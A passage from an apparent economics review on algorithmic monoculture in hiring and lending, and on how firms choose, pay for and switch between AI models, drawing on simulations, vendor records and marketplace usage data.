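With the shared model, an applicant whose single estimate is above the common cutoff gets an offer from every employer, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. An applicant worth 0.6 must therefore weigh a 60% chance of the ideal job under the shared model against near-certainty of some job under separate models. The applicant worth 0.3 does better under the shared model, but takes a job that would otherwise go to someone more able whom the model underrates. Hedden and Raghavan add that successful applicants may be able to use their multiple offers to bargain for higher wages.

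In Peng and Garg's simulations, the main comparisons also held when applicants tended to prefer the same employers, although fewer applicants then got their first choice under either system.

A shared model also makes extra applications less useful, since each one produces the same estimate. When evaluators are independent, each application is a new chance, which favours people who can apply for more jobs. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues using real résumés, making 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all employers used the same language model, and multiplied it by about seven when employers ranked people at random.

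### Employers chasing the same people

A stable matching assumes that employers fill all their jobs. Baek and colleagues study a market with a single round of interviews, where some jobs may go unfilled. Every employer sees the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's probability of passing an interview. Each employer can interview a fixed share of the applicants, makes an offer to everyone who passes, and loses some of them to rivals.

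Suppose two employers can each interview 20% of applicants, and anyone who passes one interview would pass the other. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both employers interview the top 20%, together they hire 18% of the pool. In equilibrium, they divide the top 40% between them and hire 32%. Neither has a reason to interview the other's candidates, because even someone certain to pass would have two offers and join it only half the time, while everyone on its own list has at least a 60% chance of passing.

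Baek and colleagues call the ratio of these totals, here about 1.8, the price of naive selection. As interview capacity shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches the number of employers, since 20 employers who all pursue the same few people hire no more than one employer would. If capacity is fixed, the ratio levels off as the number of employers grows. When each employer can interview 20% of applicants, it approaches 2.8, or 5 if an applicant's interview results are independent of each other.

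Employers' own hiring records do little to help them find the better strategy. Baek and colleagues calculate that an employer can need hundreds of observations just to tell which of two groups of applicants yields more hires. A hiring platform could solve the problem by publishing how many employers are pursuing each candidate, much as information about spare capacity helped the freight buyers.

### The objection from exclusion

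Critics of monoculture worry most about the person whom every employer rejects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an algorithm's arbitrary decisions, which are not usually a moral problem in themselves, become one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because they can then shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and others, 2022) warns that monoculture could "institutionalize systemic exclusion and reinscribe social hierarchy".

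Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, from O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One employer after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

They reply that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job under either system. A candidate rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next, because the first employer's runner-up may be at the top of the list when the second one hires. Separate algorithms don't guarantee anyone a job either, since a candidate whom every employer ranks second can end up without one if each employer has a different favourite.

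The two systems may still exclude different people. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, a single algorithm would certainly exclude a whole group, while a mixture might let in someone from every group. If no algorithm were that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, and it would do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect one case more than the other, and they note that bias is easier to find when one algorithm determines the outcome.

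The reply is sound if employers fill their posts, but congestion can prevent that. In Baek and colleagues' two-employer market, when both employers interview the top 20%, 14% of the pool miss out on jobs they would have had in equilibrium. Congestion is a bigger problem than Hedden and Raghavan's small caveat suggests when interviews are scarce and employers do not hold a second round.

### When the number of places can change

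Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending, arguing that creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a lender that finds more creditworthy customers can often raise more money, in which case the number of loans depends on how lenders judge applicants.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan and 200 would not, and that each of three lenders misjudges 20% of each group and lends to everyone it approves. If the lenders share a model, all three reject the same 160 creditworthy people, compared with only about six if their models are independent. The exclusion objection is therefore much stronger here than in a market with fixed places. But independent models also raise the number of borrowers who default from 40 to about 98, and their share of all borrowers from 6% to 11%. Lenders would probably respond by tightening their standards, which would shut out some of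 the creditworthy people again.

Rejection at the first stage may also be a harm in itself. Creel holds that candidates have had a chance only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan instead compare candidates rejected at this stage to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance of winning the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, but they think it is often worth little without the job.

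The sporting comparison suits a single vacancy better than a long search for work. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, point out that repeated rejection may drive people out of the labour force, and that long unemployment can damage their finances and health. Two hiring systems can leave the same number of people out of work each month, even if only one of them leaves out the same people all year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would change its ranking as candidates gained experience or qualifications, and that a set of independent algorithms might also reject the same person year after year. How fast rankings change depends on the algorithm's design, and Bommasani and colleagues studied a vendor whose assessments changed slowly.

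### What happened to four million applications

The vendor, pymetrics, judged applicants by how they played online games. It kept the results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application a person made in that time. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, so the evidence predates the wide use of language models in hiring. Most employers did not share a model with another employer, but pymetrics built all the models from much the same games.

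Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. For every number of applications, the rate of total rejection was higher than the researchers' own estimate for independent decisions, which used each position's actual rejection rate.

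To see whether these people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models, so nobody failed everywhere. But applicants who chose among positions related to their earlier ones would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

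The burden also differed by race. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the software recommended Black applicants at significantly less than four-fifths of the rate for the most recommended group. The four-fifths threshold is a standard American test for possible discrimination. Combining all positions hides this disparity, because the overall recommendation rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants.

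These records cannot show how much of the repeated rejection was a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and weaker applicants would fail more often under any system. They compared their results with an earlier field experiment, in which Kline and others sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and others had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removes an ordinary reason for employers to agree. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence of a shared vendor's effect than it first seems.

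### Tests with language models

In tests of language models, some applicants were rejected by every employer even when the employers used different models. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 employers used models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would be 0.3% if the rankings were independent and 75% if all the employers used the same model. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job.

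When Kim and colleagues fixed the number of jobs instead, successful applicants got jobs with employers they liked better when all employers used the same model, as Peng and Garg predict. Employers did worst with a single model chosen at random. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the similarity of their errors.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open-weight models from ten organisations. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. The base models, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. After the further training that turns base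 models into assistants, they excluded 17.3%.

Most of the increase seems to come from the finished models agreeing about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. In a choice between two people, the one nearly every model rejects may be less qualified. But the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions of candidates and 14.5% of the younger versions, and qualifications cannot explain this difference because both versions had the same ones. An older applicant could not escape this bias just by applying to employers with different suppliers.

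### Pooling the employers' judgments

Hedden and Raghavan simulated employers hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled model, which gave each applicant the average of all the employers' estimates, selected the best people. Independent evaluators came close behind, and an ordinary single model was somewhat further back. The order was the same whether employers hired one at a time or filled ten jobs each at once.

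Averaging works well here because independent errors partly cancel. With 25 employers, it cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. But the best way to pool estimates depends on the kind of error. In Peng and Garg's market with evenly spread errors, averaging 25 estimates would select people worth about 0.747, slightly less than the 0.749 from independent evaluators. Using each applicant's highest estimate would match the independent evaluators exactly.

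Sharing a model also affects what employers learn. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each taking the option with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, a good option that began with a run of bad luck could lose all its users permanently. Hedden and Raghavan then divided the people into groups with separate records. Some groups were more likely to keep using the good option, so the combined results identified it more often. They proved that separate records have this advantage whenever the choices continue long enough.

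Hiring forces some exploration, because employers cannot all take the same person. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether this is enough by simulating 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Employers with separate initial information still hired better people than employers with one shared set, and the data available at the end was more reliable for identifying the best candidates. When employers pooled all the initial information, they hired much better people than under either arrangement, and the final data was about as good as with separate information. The simulation assumes that employers see how everyone else's hires perform, which real employers would rarely disclose. A real platform could also explore on purpose by showing recruiters some less proven candidates, as LinkedIn already does.

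### Who would pay for a pooled model

The main practical obstacle to a pooled model is cost. In Hedden and Raghavan's example, one employer might use a personality test and another study applicants' social media, and each extra source costs money but adds little to the rest.

Employers would also have little reason to contribute estimates to the pool. In the simulated market, adding a 25th employer's estimates to those of 24 others reduces the standard deviation of the pooled error from 0.102 to 0.100. That employer would pay for all of its own evaluations but share the tiny benefit with 24 rivals, so it would rather use the pool without contributing. If most employers did the same, the pooled model would be little better than an ordinary one.

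A vendor could pay for the extra assessments and charge all its clients, but only if the clients could tell that its rankings had improved. This is hard to judge when employers never see how rejected candidates would have performed. An employer whose information reveals good candidates that rivals overlook would also have a reason not to share it.

Pooling could also create a legal problem like the one in the RealPage case. Bommasani and colleagues warn that competition for workers may weaken if rival employers rely on the same vendor, particularly if they combine their data to train its algorithms. A pool of only applicant assessments would be less risky than one that included pay offers, but it would still give rival employers a common view of whom to hire.

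## How firms buy model access: usage records from 2023 to 2026

In most of the theories of hiring, pricing and platform competition, each firm chooses one AI model and relies on it. Usage records show to what extent firms actually do this, how long they stay with a model and what they pay. Demirer and colleagues assembled the most detailed records so far, from two marketplaces that each cover only part of the market.

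### What the two marketplaces cover

The OpenRouter data include prices and token counts for each model, with continuous daily usage from January 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage. Because the data are mostly totals for each model, they show that one model gained usage and another lost it, but rarely whether the same customers switched.

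The records from Microsoft's Azure cloud show what each firm used each day from July 2023 to June 2025. These customers are probably larger and more established. But Azure offered a limited range of models, and only OpenAI's were widely used there. Microsoft began selling Anthropic's models after the study period, so a firm that bought GPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would appear in these records as a customer of OpenAI alone.

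Neither source includes firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or that run open-weight models on their own computers. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year. If all of it came from OpenRouter's 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through the site in July 2026. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that enterprise spending on API access had already reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025, after more than doubling in six months.

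The 2026 version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only OpenRouter data, so the evidence on individual firms comes from the 2025 working paper.

### Turnover at the top

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI gained share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, in August. The shares of individual models changed faster. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens that month, up from about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them existed.

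A model creator's share can change a lot even if no customers leave, so large shifts in share don't necessarily show that customers switch suppliers easily. Suppose a creator supplies 50 of the 100 tokens in a market. If the market doubles and the creator keeps all its customers but supplies only 10 of the 100 new tokens, its share falls from 50% to 30%.

The launches that Demirer and colleagues examined suggest that much of the turnover was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Google's launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new usage without displacing any leading model. MIT FutureTech's summary of this work, *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, reports that demand for new models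 rarely comes from other developers' customers. But the comparison covers only about 20 days on either side of each launch, so it would miss firms that take months to switch.

Version changes have since become even quicker. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most traffic on the gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel goes to models less than two months old. Large companies seem to be slower. In a survey described in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, 75% of Anthropic's customers and 46% of OpenAI's ran their supplier's newest models in production, and many companies kept older models that "work well enough". A firm can change models every two months and still depend on one supplier.

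### Each task has its favourite

Concentration is much higher within individual tasks than in the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, and programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The scores were about as high whether calculated by model or by creator, so a creator that led a task usually did so with one model.

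The index for models, divided by 10,000, is the chance that two tokens picked at random came from the same model. That chance was nearly 80% in translation and between 30% and 50% in programming. These figures are more relevant to monoculture than the lower figure for all tasks together, because rival deployers usually do the same kind of work. But they are based on token counts, so a single very busy translation app could account for most of the tokens in its category.

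Vercel's records show a similar split between providers by task. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic received at least 72% of June's spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. Google's models processed 57% of the tokens used by personal assistants but less than 2% of those used by coding agents.

### A large discount and few takers

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for their benchmark index scores, the length of text they can handle and whether they support step-by-step reasoning. Open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones. The discount ranged from 85% to 91% across versions of the calculation, which the abstract rounds to 90%. It stayed at 85% or more in the two versions that also adjust for who made the model, so brand alone cannot explain it. Competition between the many sellers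 of open-weight models pushes prices towards the cost of running them.

Yet most buyers paid the higher price. In the working paper's weekly figures, open-weight models rose from about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The August peak doesn't fit the paper's introduction, which describes the share as consistently below 30%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses some real differences in ability, or that users value open-weight models less because of weaker reputations, privacy worries or a lack of customer support.

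Buyers often chose models less capable than the best available. In December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index, when the best scored above 0.7. Average prices ranged from $0.17 per million input tokens for translation to $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

Among sellers of the same open-weight model, a 1% price cut increased a seller's usage by only about 1.1%, far less than one would expect for an identical product. Sellers do differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the seller, but the weak response suggests that many customers do not compare sellers closely.

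### One model, two models or three families

Demirer and colleagues define multihoming as using at least two models in the same month. In the Azure records, the share of firms doing so rose steadily from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But in June 2025 most multihoming firms put more than 90% of their usage on one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% of their usage to a second model.

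Nearly all of Azure's popular models came from OpenAI, so a firm could count as multihoming while using only one supplier's models. This happened when a firm used GPT-4o for hard questions and GPT-4o mini for easy ones, or spent part of a month moving from one version of GPT to the next. The records can also understate multihoming because they omit models that firms bought elsewhere.

A much higher figure appeared in Fortune in October 2026. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, by the entrepreneur Messer (2026), showed that the share of enterprises "running three or more AI model families" had risen from 68% to 81%. A family is one creator's line of models, such as Claude or Gemini. The numbers match a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the firm's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* counts enterprises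 with three or more families "in testing or production". That would include a company that ran models from one family and was only testing two others.

| | Azure records | Andreessen Horowitz survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | firms buying models on Azure | 100 technology leaders at very large companies |
| What counts | two or more models used in a month | three or more families in testing or production |
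| Purchases from other suppliers | left out | included |
| Result | about 25% in mid-2023, 50% in mid-2025 | 68%, then 81% less than a year later |
| Division of usage between models | measured | not part of the result |

Both results can be true of the same company. Suppose a bank sends 940 million tokens a month to GPT-4o and 60 million to GPT-4o mini, both on Azure, while one team tests Claude on Amazon's cloud and another tests Gemini on Google's. The Azure records would show two models, with 94% of usage on one of them, while the survey would count three model families.

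Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026) reports that the apps with the least traffic mostly use one model, while most apps with over a million requests use 11 or more. Some of the reported growth in multihoming comes from how providers are counted. Databricks, a data company that publishes an index of its customers' AI use, counts every provider that a company has used since 20 July 2026, so a company that tried a second provider once in August still counts as using two in November.

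Multihoming can increase within firms without increasing variety between them. If a hundred firms each use the same three model families but put 90% of their work on the same model, two tasks picked from different firms will both run on that model 81% of the time. If each firm instead uses only one model and the firms divide evenly among four, two firms picked at random will use the same model about 25% of the time. A rejected job applicant who tries another employer needs variety between firms, which neither the Azure records nor the survey measures.

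### The growth of open-weight models in 2026

The small share that Demirer and colleagues recorded for open-weight models is out of date. On Vercel's gateway, it was 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* gives 36% for July, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, gives 56% for August. In October, heise online (2026) reported that it had passed 70%. Spending rose much less. The last column below is calculated from the two shares.

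| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average price per token, relative to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 18% |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 13% |

These prices are not adjusted for quality, so the gap partly reflects differences in what customers bought. Vercel also values usage at list prices, which may be higher than what large customers pay.

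A few heavy users account for much of the shift to open-weight models. In June, these models handled 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production. Databricks's customers have adopted open-weight models more slowly than Vercel's. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of Databricks customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

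By then the difference in quality was small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model about four months behind the best closed ones in September, and three points behind the leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. That 40% discount is much smaller than 90%. The largest savings come from modest models such as DeepSeek's Flash series, which are good enough for routine work.

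Cheaper access has not spread usage evenly. In July, the top five models on OpenRouter came from five different Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). American firms contributed heavily to this, with Chinese models handling 60% of the tokens US businesses used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. By early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled more than half of the tokens that went to the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the only Anthropic or OpenAI models in the top ten, together handled about 12%.

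The leaders are different when measured by spending. Four American developers received 95% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, with 61% going to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Like the earlier leads, this one did not last. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) adds that Google's share of the two companies' combined spending rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, after the launch of Gemini 4 Neon.

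Surveys of large companies disagree on which model provider leads. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives OpenAI 56% of enterprise spending on models, citing the Andreessen Horowitz survey. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, puts Anthropic first with 40% and OpenAI second with 27%, according to the blog kcalhoon. A market-share figure means little without the customers covered, the unit of measurement and the month.

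### Quality, and the cost of finding out

The simplest reason for firms to choose the same model is that it is the best one for their work. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release, as one would expect if each version was better and users could tell. Trivia and marketing apps, which gain less from a more capable model, were slower to upgrade.

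However, it is expensive for a deployer to compare models on its own work, because it has to collect real cases, run them and have someone judge the answers. Suppose this costs $20,000 and there is a one-in-five chance of finding a model worth $50,000 more to the firm than the market leader. The expected gain is $10,000, which is less than the test costs, so the firm should use the leader without testing. A firm with ten times the traffic would gain ten times as much from a better model and should run the test. This would explain why small apps on Vercel's gateway mostly use one model, although large apps also have more kinds of task to divide among models.

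### A cascade of sensible choices

A firm that doesn't test models can look at what other firms have chosen. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that people who each do this rationally can all make the wrong choice.

Models A and B are equally likely to be the better one for a certain kind of work. Each firm runs a test that identifies the better model 70% of the time. The firms choose in turn, and each sees the earlier firms' choices but not their test results. A firm follows its own test if the evidence is evenly balanced.

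The first firm follows its own test. The second does the same, since a conflicting result only balances the evidence from the first firm's choice. Now suppose both have chosen A and the third firm's test favours B. The third firm knows of two results for A and one for B, so it chooses A, which is still more likely to be better. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have chosen A whatever its test showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does every firm after it.

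| First two tests | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the better model | 49% | every later firm chooses the better model |
| Both favour the worse model | 9% | every later firm chooses the worse model |
| They disagree | 42% | the next two firms start again from even odds |

The firms therefore settle on the worse model with probability 9 ÷ (49 + 9), or about 16%. By the tenth firm, there is a 99% chance that they have settled on one of the two models. If 25 firms had shared their results and followed the majority, they would have chosen the worse model less than 2% of the time.

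Copying still serves each firm well, because a firm that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time. The harm is that firms now make the same mistakes, and later firms don't learn the result of a copying firm's own test. A firm that expects to copy also has no reason to pay for a test.

OpenRouter provides the conditions for a cascade because it publishes a ranking of models by usage but not why users chose them. A deployer might take a model's huge lead in the ranking as the judgment of thousands of firms, but in the example, the choices of a hundred firms using model A rest on only two tests.

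A cascade is fragile for the same reason. Suppose an independent laboratory publishes a test that favours B and is right 90% of the time. The two original tests make A about 5.4 times as likely as B, but the new one makes B 9 times as likely as A, so B is ahead. New firms whose own tests favour A will still choose A, and the rest will choose B. Every major release brings new public evidence and can start a new cascade, so rapid turnover doesn't prove that firms judge models for themselves.

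Unlike the firms in this example, real deployers also see how a model performs in use and can change their minds. So cascades should matter most where performance is hard to observe, as in hiring.

### Safety in a common choice

The person who chooses an AI model may care about their own reputation as well as the firm's profit. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) analyzes managers who want to be thought competent. It assumes that skilled managers tend to agree because they all perceive something real, while unskilled managers' opinions are random. A manager who agrees with others therefore looks skilled, and one who fails alone looks worse than one who fails alongside others. Managers may then ignore their own information and follow others, even when they believe the others are wrong.

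An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a manager's choice of model. Suppose the popular model causes a serious failure in 6% of years, always at every firm at once, and a lesser-known model causes one in 4% of years. The manager loses 10 points of reputation by failing alone but only 2 by failing along with competitors. The expected loss is 0.12 points a year with the popular model and 0.40 with the lesser-known one, so the manager picks the popular model even though it fails more often. The public is worse off when all the firms fail together, because customers can't switch to a competitor.

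This motive should be strongest in large organisations, where managers answer for their decisions, and weaker in start-ups run by their owners. The slower adoption of open-weight models among Databricks's customers fits that pattern. But large companies may also have stricter rules on data, existing contracts with suppliers of closed models or harder tasks, and any of these would produce the same difference.

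### Tools and training costs

Popularity can also make a model more useful. Developers write software, guides and ready-made connections for the most widely used models, which attracts more users. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It differs from a cascade because later firms benefit from choosing what earlier ones chose.

Some of these benefits now extend to rival models, for instance through OpenRouter's common interface. For its coding benchmark, Databricks runs models from companies such as DeepSeek, Google and Meta inside either Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. A firm can therefore use the most popular tool without using its maker's model, although a tool may work best with the model it was designed for.

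The number of suppliers depends on costs. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) note that training a leading model is very expensive but serving one more customer is cheap. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A supplier that sells a quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million. If ten suppliers split those sales equally, each has an average cost of $11 per million. The largest supplier can therefore undercut the others, and new entrants need enormous sales to catch up. Scarce talent, data and computing power add to its advantage. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly or a small group of producers.

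Since then, entry has followed this pattern only for closed models. Demirer and colleagues counted ten creators of closed models on OpenRouter in April 2025 and still ten in December. Over the year to December, the total number of creators rose from 43 to 85, and nearly all of the newcomers made open-weight models. Many of these creators modify existing models, which costs far less than training a leading one. The companies that host open-weight models avoid the training cost, and their number rose from 27 to 90.

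High fixed costs explain why deployers have few leading models to choose from, but not why they choose the same one, because ten suppliers could in principle each have a tenth of the market.

### Which explanations the records can separate

In the usage data, different models lead in programming, translation and personal assistance. This would not happen if one model were best at everything and buyers cared only about quality. Newly released models also account for most of the traffic within months, so the first popular model cannot have locked everyone in.

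It is much harder to tell whether firms chose a model for its quality or copied other firms. When a good model becomes popular, token counts don't distinguish the firms that tested it from the firms that copied them. The low share of open-weight models in 2025, despite their discount, could equally be due to herding, managers' caution, or benchmarks that overrated those models. Their rise in 2026 doesn't show which explanation is right, because the models improved at the same time as more firms gained experience with them.

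A clean test would change how popular a model looks without changing the model. OpenRouter, for example, could show its usage ranking to some customers and hide it from others. If those who saw it chose the top models more often, the difference would measure how much customers copy each other.

When AI companies try out unreleased models on OpenRouter under false names, they come close to testing how much their reputation affects demand. In 2025, developers could use GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha" without knowing that it came from OpenAI. Comparing its use under the two names could have shown how much OpenAI's name mattered to buyers if the price had been the same, but the disguised version was free.

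Inertia is also hard to identify from usage records. A firm that keeps its supplier because nobody has looked at the alternatives has the same record as one that has found a better model but cannot afford to switch.

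## The cost of moving a working product to another model

A deployer may know of a cheaper or better model and still keep its old one, because switching would cost more than it is worth. A firm that pays $50,000 a month for one model would save $10,000 a month by moving to a rival that does the same work for 20% less. But its engineers would have to adapt the prompts, test the new model and change the software around it. Security staff and lawyers would have to approve the supplier, and the old contract may have months left to run. Researchers have measured some of these costs, but the evidence for others is anecdotal.

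### Rewriting the prompts

Prompts that engineers have tuned for one model can fail on another, even a newer one from the same company. Tursio sells software that turns plain-language questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, when a question mentioned a change "over time", the model sometimes left out the command that sorts the results. After Tursio rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months and later ones a couple of weeks.

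Verint, which sells customer-service software, had less trouble. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team adapted the prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the adapted prompts was clearly better than the original.

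Results from controlled experiments are just as mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on others, using 400 logical-inference questions and 11 models, and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to another model improved the new model's results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases and worsened them in 16.

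Both experiments compare the borrowed prompt with the new model's own baseline. A deployer also needs to know how well the new model could do with a prompt written for it. In an example from Not Diamond's *Better models, worse results*, a prompt scored 82.5% on GPT-4o and 80% on Claude Sonnet 4, but an adapted version scored 89% on Sonnet 4. A deployer who kept the old prompt would have seen a drop of only 2.5 points, while scoring nine points below the adapted version. Not Diamond sells automatic prompt adaptation, and its claim that engineers spend up to 40 hours adapting prompts by hand is anecdotal.

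Automation may greatly reduce the work of adapting prompts to a new model. In *PromptBridge*, Wang (2025) reports that automatic conversion improved accuracy on the new model and reduced migration effort. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* describes a system that matched experts' prompts with 97% less manual iteration. Instructions about meaning transferred reliably, but rules about output format still needed separate work.

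### Testing the new model

Moving to a model with a higher average score doesn't guarantee that a product will keep working. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5's average accuracy was higher than GPT-5.4's on all three benchmarks, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Yet GPT-5.5 was reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions, meaning its chance of answering correctly was lower by at least 20 points and by more than random variation would explain. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models sometimes failed, so a product that does easier work would probably change less.

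Deployers can automate part of the testing, but they need people to check the automatic grader. Verint's assessors judged 146 answers by hand. On the company's own test questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 37% of the wrong answers. Casey and colleagues used the human judgments to correct for such errors. Verint migrates about once a year and can reuse those judgments the next time.

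Many developers seem to skip testing when they switch models. In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Kim (2026) studied public code changes on GitHub that moved applications off models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. A firm that skips testing pays less for the migration, but its customers may find the errors instead.

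### Changing the software

In Kim's records, the work also grows with the complexity of the application. The table gives medians for nearly 4,000 changes. Retrieval applications look up documents for the model to use in its answer.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

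The figure for fine-tuned models comes from only 62 cases. Automatic matching also picked up many changes that were not real migrations. Among the migrations that two people confirmed, the median change was 7 lines of code for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other types. Lines of code are a rough guide to working hours, and public projects may be simpler than commercial products.

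Switching models may require more than changing the model name, even in a simple application. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones accepted, such as a limit on output length. Models from different companies also differ in how they treat standing instructions and format answers. Verint rejected both of the OpenAI open-weight models it considered because they could not consistently produce the XML that its software reads. The engineers quickly fixed a similar problem with Qwen3-32B by adding examples to the prompt.

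### Fine-tuned versions and caches

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of one particular model, so the result can't be used with another. The deployer can reuse its training examples, but it must pay for new training and new tests. *Don't Start Over*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, describes the same problem with soft prompts, which are sets of numbers trained to adapt a model to an individual user. These become obsolete when the model changes, and the paper proposes an adapter that converts them, which costs less than full retraining. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, as Intercom did for Apex, can at least switch hosting companies without retraining.

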